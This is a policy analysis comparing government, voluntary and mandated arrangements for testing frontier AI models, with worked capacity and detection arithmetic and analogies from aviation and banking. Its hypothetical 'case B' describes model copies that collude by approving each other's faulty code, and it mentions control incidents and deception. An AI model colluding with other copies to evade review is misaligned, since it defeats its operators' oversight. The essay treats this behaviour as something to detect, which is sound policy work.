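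Financial auditors have long faced the conflict of interest that comes from being paid by the companies they assess. In the United States, audit firms must disclose relationships that might affect their independence, and senior auditors must wait a year before taking a top financial job at a client. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group that sets conditions for credible assessments, wants evaluators to control their own reports and to refuse any payment that depends on the result. These rules help, but auditors and evaluators still have an incentive to please clients who could renew their contracts. A levy on AI developers could remove that incentive if a public body collected the money and chose the evaluators.

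In a Federation of American Scientists proposal, Mingyan (Iris) Liu recommends that the Defense Department designate some federally funded research and development centres to assess models under the June 2026 order. These centres, which include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, are private or university-run bodies that work mainly for government agencies. They already have secure buildings, staff with security clearances and experience with cybersecurity. Their government contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money.

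Officials would still make the final decision about each model. Liu compares this with FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves cloud computing services for its own use. The arrangement would add an outside technical check, which the present framework lacks.

The centres would be independent of developers but not of the government. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already pays several of them. A centre might hesitate to tell the department, an important customer, that its threshold was wrong. The centres would also depend on developers to submit their models, because the proposal keeps the order's voluntary approach. The proposal would work best for hacking, where the centres have experience, and less well for dangers such as deception, which few of their staff have studied.

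### Too few assessors

Most current evidence about embedded assessments comes from work by four people. Keeping permanent teams at every leading developer and producing a detailed report each quarter would take many more people. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation organisations might have to move staff away from pre-deployment testing. If they did, a new legal duty to carry out embedded assessments would partly replace that testing.

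Supporters of mandates reply that demand for audits will create a supply of auditors. This is plausible over several years, and Illinois has allowed some time by starting its audits in 2028. Standard contracts and shared methods would also save work. But people with the right skills can earn more at the developers, and the waiting periods that protect an evaluator's independence make the job less attractive. If a law required audits before enough good auditors were available, developers would end up hiring bad ones.

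Khan questions whether a private industry is needed. She argues that with only about five frontier developers to assess, a government team might be quicker to set up and more independent. This is a strong argument as long as the number of developers stays small. But a government team would still have to compete for the same scarce staff, and its superiors could pressure it, as CAISI's recent history shows.

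### A compulsory test that cannot stop a release

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposes combining a legal duty with government testers. Developers of the most capable models would have to submit them to CAISI before public release, once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. CAISI would test both the model's abilities and its safeguards, and recommend improvements. The developer, not CAISI, would decide whether to launch the model, but would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

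The law would also set a deadline for CAISI. If CAISI missed it, for example because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. This is a sensible provision, since an understaffed agency could otherwise hold up every new model for months. But, as Khan argues, the requirement would then be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. With its present budget, CAISI might miss many deadlines, and a government that disliked the tests could weaken them by cutting the budget, without changing the law.

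A developer might also gain by handing over a model late or answering questions slowly. Congress could prevent this by starting the evaluation period only when CAISI had everything it needed. It could also require a developer to disclose at launch if the evaluation was unfinished.

The duty to publish is the best part of the proposal. White House officials could not have suppressed CAISI's results so easily in June if the law had required developers to release them. However, a developer would have to decide what to withhold for security reasons, so an independent body would need to review those decisions.

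Besides this test before public release, OpenAI wants yearly independent audits, and regular assessments of the most advanced developers by organisations that CAISI has certified. These would cover models in internal use, which the test would miss. Khan objects that the certified organisations do not exist yet, and that there is no agreed way to measure some of the dangers on OpenAI's list, including loss of control and AI that speeds up its own development.

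She also worries that Congress might remove state laws before CAISI is ready, in which case California's disclosure rules could disappear with nothing working in their place. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Lehane argues that states should not carry out highly technical reviews, because federal experts have classified information and more resources. That argument is reasonable for weapons and hacking, but weak for ending state rules that only require disclosure.

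Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic published one under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Khan compares it with the FAA's approach to aircraft. A veto would give developers a much stronger reason to fix what testers find, but officials would have to agree on what counts as failing. They may be able to do so for some kinds of hacking or help with chemical weapons. Tests for deception are much less reliable, so a veto based on them could stop a safe model or give false confidence in a dangerous one. For deception, it would be better to start by requiring developers to publish the results.

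## How the models compare when targets are unknown and capacity is short

Central direction, voluntary partnership and mandated third-party testing differ in who must know about a danger beforehand and who can act on a bad result.

| | Central direction | Voluntary partnership | Mandated third-party testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the target? | A central authority | Officials and developers, who revise it as they learn | Lawmakers in outline, assessors in detail |
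| Must they know it in advance? | Yes | No | Only in general terms |
| Who tests? | Government specialists | A government institute, with access the developer grants | Outside assessors |
| Who can act on the result? | The central authority | The developer | A regulator, as far as the law allows |
| Typical failure | Officials miss a danger that is not on their list | The developer withholds a model or ignores a finding | Good assessors are scarce, so audits check documents more than models |

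Real arrangements are less tidy. Under Executive Order 14409, for example, central officials set the target but developers can stay away.

### One release and two dangers

Imagine a developer that starts using a new model internally in January and plans to launch it on 1 June.

In case A, the model has learned by March to break into a well-defended company network without help. Officials know how to measure this, because AISI's Zero Energy range tests for something very similar. Under central direction, the developer must submit the model, say on 1 April. Government specialists finish testing by 1 May, find that it exceeds the threshold, and delay the launch while banks and power companies repair their systems.

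A voluntary partner would probably notice the danger too, since it can run a similar test. If the partner gets the model in mid-May, it can tell the developer by the end of the month and warn network defenders, but the developer decides whether to launch. If the developer withholds the model, the partner first sees it when everyone else does, on 1 June. Under mandated testing, an outside assessor runs the test in May and sends the result to a regulator. The regulator can stop the launch if the law gives it power over releases. If it can only impose fines or order a company to withdraw a model, it has to wait until the model is released.

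All three arrangements can detect the capability, so the power to act matters most in case A. Central direction does best if officials have set the threshold correctly.

In case B, hundreds of copies of the model write software for the company and review each other's work. In February the reviewing copies begin to approve faulty code when another copy wrote it. Nobody told them to do this, and no official list of dangers includes it. By March an engineer has noticed odd mistakes getting through.

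Under central direction, no official is examining the model in March. When the developer submits it in April, the specialists ask it to attack a network, not to review a colleague's code, so they don't see the behaviour. Officials would most likely hear about it after an accident, and could then add it to the list for later models.

They have already begun to describe dangers of this kind. On 16 October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies define a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The copies that approve each other's bad code might well fit this definition. NIST had already held a workshop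 on managing AI incidents in May, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, so the Hugging Face break-in in July was not the only reason for the work. The practices would help in case B only if the developer recognised what it had seen and chose to report it.

Whether a voluntary partner notices the behaviour depends on how deep its access is. An institute that sends requests to the finished model in May will probably miss it. An evaluator who talks to the engineers in March could hear about it and ask for the review logs. OpenAI has since agreed to give similarly deep access to four private organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the evaluation, they can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. METR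 will look at OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards), while Goodfire will analyse models during training. OpenAI hopes they will find failures it "may not have anticipated". This arrangement is the best available for noticing case B early, but the developer still decides what to do about it.

Mandated testing would work in case B only if the law covered internal use and gave assessors a right to the logs. A resident assessor with that right might notice the behaviour in March and take it to a regulator before the launch, but an annual compliance auditor probably wouldn't. Courts can act without a testing law, but usually much later. IT Pro reports that California has sued OpenAI and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

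### When forty evaluators are not enough

In the imagined release, somebody had time to test the model. Suppose instead that developers release 30 frontier models a year and that a thorough evaluation takes 60 person-weeks. Testing all of them would take 30 × 60 = 1,800 person-weeks a year. An institute with 40 evaluators who each work 44 weeks a year can supply 40 × 44 = 1,760. These figures are invented, though an institute of 40 would be much smaller than AISI and perhaps about the size of CAISI.

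The institute falls short by 40 person-weeks a year, or two-thirds of one evaluation, so after three years it has a backlog of two evaluations. One more evaluator would close the gap, since 41 evaluators working 44 weeks a year would provide 1,804 person-weeks, and the institute needs 1,800.

Deadlines are a bigger problem. Thirty days, the longest period of early access under the US order, is about 4.3 weeks. To finish 60 person-weeks in that time, the institute needs about 14 people on one model. Its 40 evaluators can therefore handle two models at once but not three, which would take 42. Thirty releases a year is about 2.5 every 30 days. If they arrived at random, three or more would arrive in about 45 per cent of 30-day periods, and the institute would have to miss a deadline or cut a test short. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that nobody is on holiday and that 14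 people can divide the work perfectly.

Khan points out that the main costs of evaluations are scarce experts and secure facilities for classified work, and that running the evaluations is cheap compared with training a model. More computers would therefore not solve the problem.

Some tests need far less labour once they are built. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that makes data and tests for AI, published a chemistry benchmark it had developed with CAISSI. The benchmark has 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and Scale ran it on roughly 30 models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models were right about half the time, and the best ones about two-thirds of the time. They usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. Experts had to write and review the questions, but the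 same test could then be used on every new model. There is no comparable short cut for dangers like the one in case B, because an evaluator has to search without knowing what to look for. A busy institute may well drop that search first, since it has no deadline and often finds nothing.

American bank supervision offers evidence of what can happen when a regulator loses its inspectors. In the 1980s, a regional supervisor of savings and loans, which are banks that mainly make home loans, moved its office. Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* reports that 37 of the 48 supervision staff left instead of moving, leaving two field agents to watch almost 500 institutions. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) found that the reduced oversight led institutions to make riskier loans and grow faster, and made them more likely to fail.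 The regulator also took longer to close insolvent institutions, which made their failures more expensive. An earlier version of the study, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (2017), reported that the extra risk-taking stopped after examiners arrived from other parts of the country.

The comparison institutions followed the same regulations, so the study is good evidence that rules without inspectors are weak. AI developers differ from savings and loans in many ways, most obviously in having no insured deposits to gamble with, but they too would know when a testing body had too few people to examine them properly.

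Each model of state involvement copes with a shortage differently. A central authority can raise its threshold so that fewer AI models need testing. If only ten of the 30 qualified, the work would fall to 600 person-weeks, but officials would learn nothing about the other 20. A voluntary partner can choose the AI models it expects to learn most from. A body with a legal duty to test every AI model cannot choose, so the law has to specify what happens when testing runs late. OpenAI's proposal for compulsory evaluation would let the developer launch anyway. Khan suggests a limited extension instead. If the extension doubled the time to 60 days, each evaluation would need only seven people and the institute could run five at once. But each evaluation would occupy its team for twice as long, so the extension would help in a busy month but would not reduce the yearly backlog.

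### Coverage, detection and action

Testing prevents harm only if the danger is on the list of targets, testers detect it, and someone acts effectively on it. The chance of all three is c × d × a, where c is the share of dangers on the list, d is the chance that testers detect a listed danger, and a is the chance that someone acts effectively on a detected danger.

Suppose officials under central direction list half of the dangers but are good at detecting and stopping them, so that c is 0.5 and both d and a are 0.9. Their chance of preventing harm is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.41. Now suppose a partnership covers more dangers because its members keep looking for new ones, but its tests are less reliable and it has no power over releases. If c is 0.8 and both d and a are 0.6, its chance is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.29. These values are also invented.

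Central direction does better in this example, even though it misses half of the dangers. But if d and a stay the same, it does worse than the partnership once c drops below 0.288 ÷ 0.81, or about 0.36. A government that had listed only a third of the dangers would have a chance of about 0.27, slightly below the partnership's 0.288.

Nobody can measure c, because that would require a complete list of dangers, including the ones nobody has thought of. Officials can only check after each incident whether their tests would have covered it. Their tests would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

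The formula also treats all dangers as equal. If the unlisted dangers include the worst ones, 0.41 overstates the appeal of central direction. The formula ignores timing, although in case B the harm may happen before anyone can act. It leaves out the benefits lost when a safe model is delayed, which would be greatest under a central authority that acts on nearly every alarm. It also leaves out deterrence. A developer that expects a strict test may fix a problem before submitting the model, so nobody would record a detection.

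Most importantly, c, d and a affect one another. A backlog lowers d and may lower c if evaluators stop looking for new dangers. A regulator's power to stop a launch raises a but could lower c and d if developers become less open.

### Using partnership to find dangers and law to act on them

Partnership's main weakness in the example is its lack of power over releases. If a law raised a from 0.6 to 0.9 and the partnership still found as many dangers, the chance of preventing harm would be 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 0.43. That is slightly higher than under central direction and much higher than under partnership alone.

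The United States has part of such a combination for nuclear risks. Since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models with the national laboratories in a Top Secret environment, according to the Asia Society Center for China Analysis' *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Officials also contributed secret information that the company lacked, and the two sides built classifiers, programs that recognise dangerous nuclear questions. They are sharing the method with other developers through an industry body. But nuclear danger was already a known target, and no law requires other developers to adopt the method.

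For case B, the combination could work in stages. An evaluator with deep access hears about the faulty reviews in March and shows that the behaviour is real. A standards body then turns the finding into a test that other evaluators can repeat. The regulator requires developers to run the test on later models and sets the consequences of failing it. Khan separates auditing and disclosure, which reveal whether a developer has met its obligations, from the consequences of not meeting them. Here, evaluators would discover problems and the regulator would apply the consequences.

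The final stage could be slow because, as Khan notes, US agencies normally have to consult the public and give reasons before they change binding rules. Open consultation makes it harder for developers to shape the rules in private, but a new model could appear before a rule addressing the previous model's faults took effect. Congress could shorten the wait by writing a broad duty into law and letting the standards body update the tests.

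Even a quick update would do nothing about the model that first showed the behaviour. To deal with that model, the regulator would need the power to pause its release or internal use when evaluators find serious evidence of an unlisted danger. An official who dislikes a company could abuse this power by claiming to have found a new danger. Abuse would be harder if the pause expired after a few weeks unless the regulator published its reasons and an independent panel agreed.

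Combining models of state involvement does not create more experts. The Asia Society Center for China Analysis argues that judging an AI model's new abilities requires regular contact with the leading developers, and that CAISI is the only part of the US government that really has it. If a separate regulator hired its own team, it might take people from CAISI and leave both with too few. A regulator that relied on CAISI's findings would need fewer staff, but developers might become more wary of CAISI.

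### Whether authority makes developers share less

A developer that tells an evaluator about a strange behaviour may regret it if a regulator then stops the launch. If enough developers keep quiet, adding authority could make testing worse. In the example, the combination is better than partnership alone until secrecy lowers c × d from 0.48 to 0.32, which means evaluators miss a third of the dangers they would otherwise find.

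Aviation regulators have worried about this for decades. From January 1968, the FAA offered immunity from its own penalties to pilots and controllers who reported near collisions (FAA, *Near Midair Collision Reporting*, 1969). When it set up a broader reporting system in 1976, it recognised that people would not trust a system run by the agency that punished them, so it asked NASA, which had no enforcement role, to receive the reports (FAA, *NASA Reporting*). NASA (2017) describes the system as a way to pick up sometimes "weak" signals and generate hypotheses, which is close to what case B requires.

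Denmark's experience shows what happens when reporting becomes a legal duty, which the NASA system cannot show because it is voluntary. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced the Danish aviation regulator to reveal what people had told it, and by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to Christensen's *Learning from Incidents* (2007). In 2001 parliament required people to report safety problems but barred the authorities from disclosing a report or prosecuting someone because of it. Over the next two years, reports of problems in flight operations rose by more than 75 per cent, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002.

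Parliament introduced the duty and the protections together, so the rise does not show how much each contributed. Dekker and Laursen report large increases in other systems that became confidential, which suggests that the protections mattered a great deal. The legal duty at least did not prevent people from being open, and exposure had done far more damage. Halving what evaluators learn would be more than enough to make the combination worse than partnership alone, although the number of reports is only a rough guide to how many dangers they reveal.

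More reports don't necessarily mean safer flying either. The Danish regulator learned from reports that aircraft were entering runways without permission, and it began a campaign on the problem in autumn 2002. According to Christensen's figures, recorded cases in private aviation rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 by 2006. The initial rise may mean that pilots had become more willing to report.

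Danish pilots and AI developers have different reasons not to report safety problems. Protection from punishment removes most of the risk for a pilot who reports a confusing runway, because the pilot loses nothing when the airport fixes it. A developer that reports a dangerous model may lose months of sales even if nobody fines it. Confidentiality is also harder to provide for AI developers. Denmark published yearly summaries of pilots' reports without names, but readers of a similar summary for frontier AI could often guess which developer had the problem, because there are only about five.

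The current American arrangement does not separate those who receive reports from those who act on them. The October practices call for developers to share control incidents and near misses with CAISSI and an NSA centre, and the NSA's director also decides which models are covered. Reporting can still work without that separation. The FAA takes part in another set of reporting programmes alongside airlines and often trade unions, and FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* puts the number of operators involved at 262. But developers would need firm rules about how officials could use their reports. Without such rules, a company that saw California's count of 80 incidents at OpenAI might decide to keep fewer records.

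Bank supervision is a closer comparison in one respect, because banks are companies that lose money when examiners find problems. The working paper *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses the fact that state and federal examiners took turns inspecting some American banks. Federal examiners were stricter, and chance largely determined which banks they were inspecting early in the 2008 financial crisis. The banks under federal examiners at that time reported more losses and paid smaller dividends. They were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, in a sample where 3.4 per cent of banks failed, and regulators closed the failing ones about a year sooner. A drawback of the stricter supervision was that these banks also lent less.

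Bank examiners exposed more losses, whereas reported losses should have fallen if strict examiners had mainly taught banks to hide problems better. Correia and colleagues found that banks often revised their accounts just after an examination. Costello, Granja and Weber (2019) found in *Do Strict Regulators Increase the Transparency of Banks?* that strict regulators were more likely to enforce such corrections. Examiners could inspect the loans themselves, so they did not have to rely on banks to volunteer bad news.

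They also knew what a bad loan looked like. Their success is therefore good evidence for adding authority in case A, where a tester with access to the model can measure the danger even if the developer isn't open about it. It is weaker evidence for case B, where an engineer's remark may be the only clue. A right to inspect logs would help evaluators follow up on such a remark, but to hear it they need something like Denmark's protections, for individual engineers as well as their employers.
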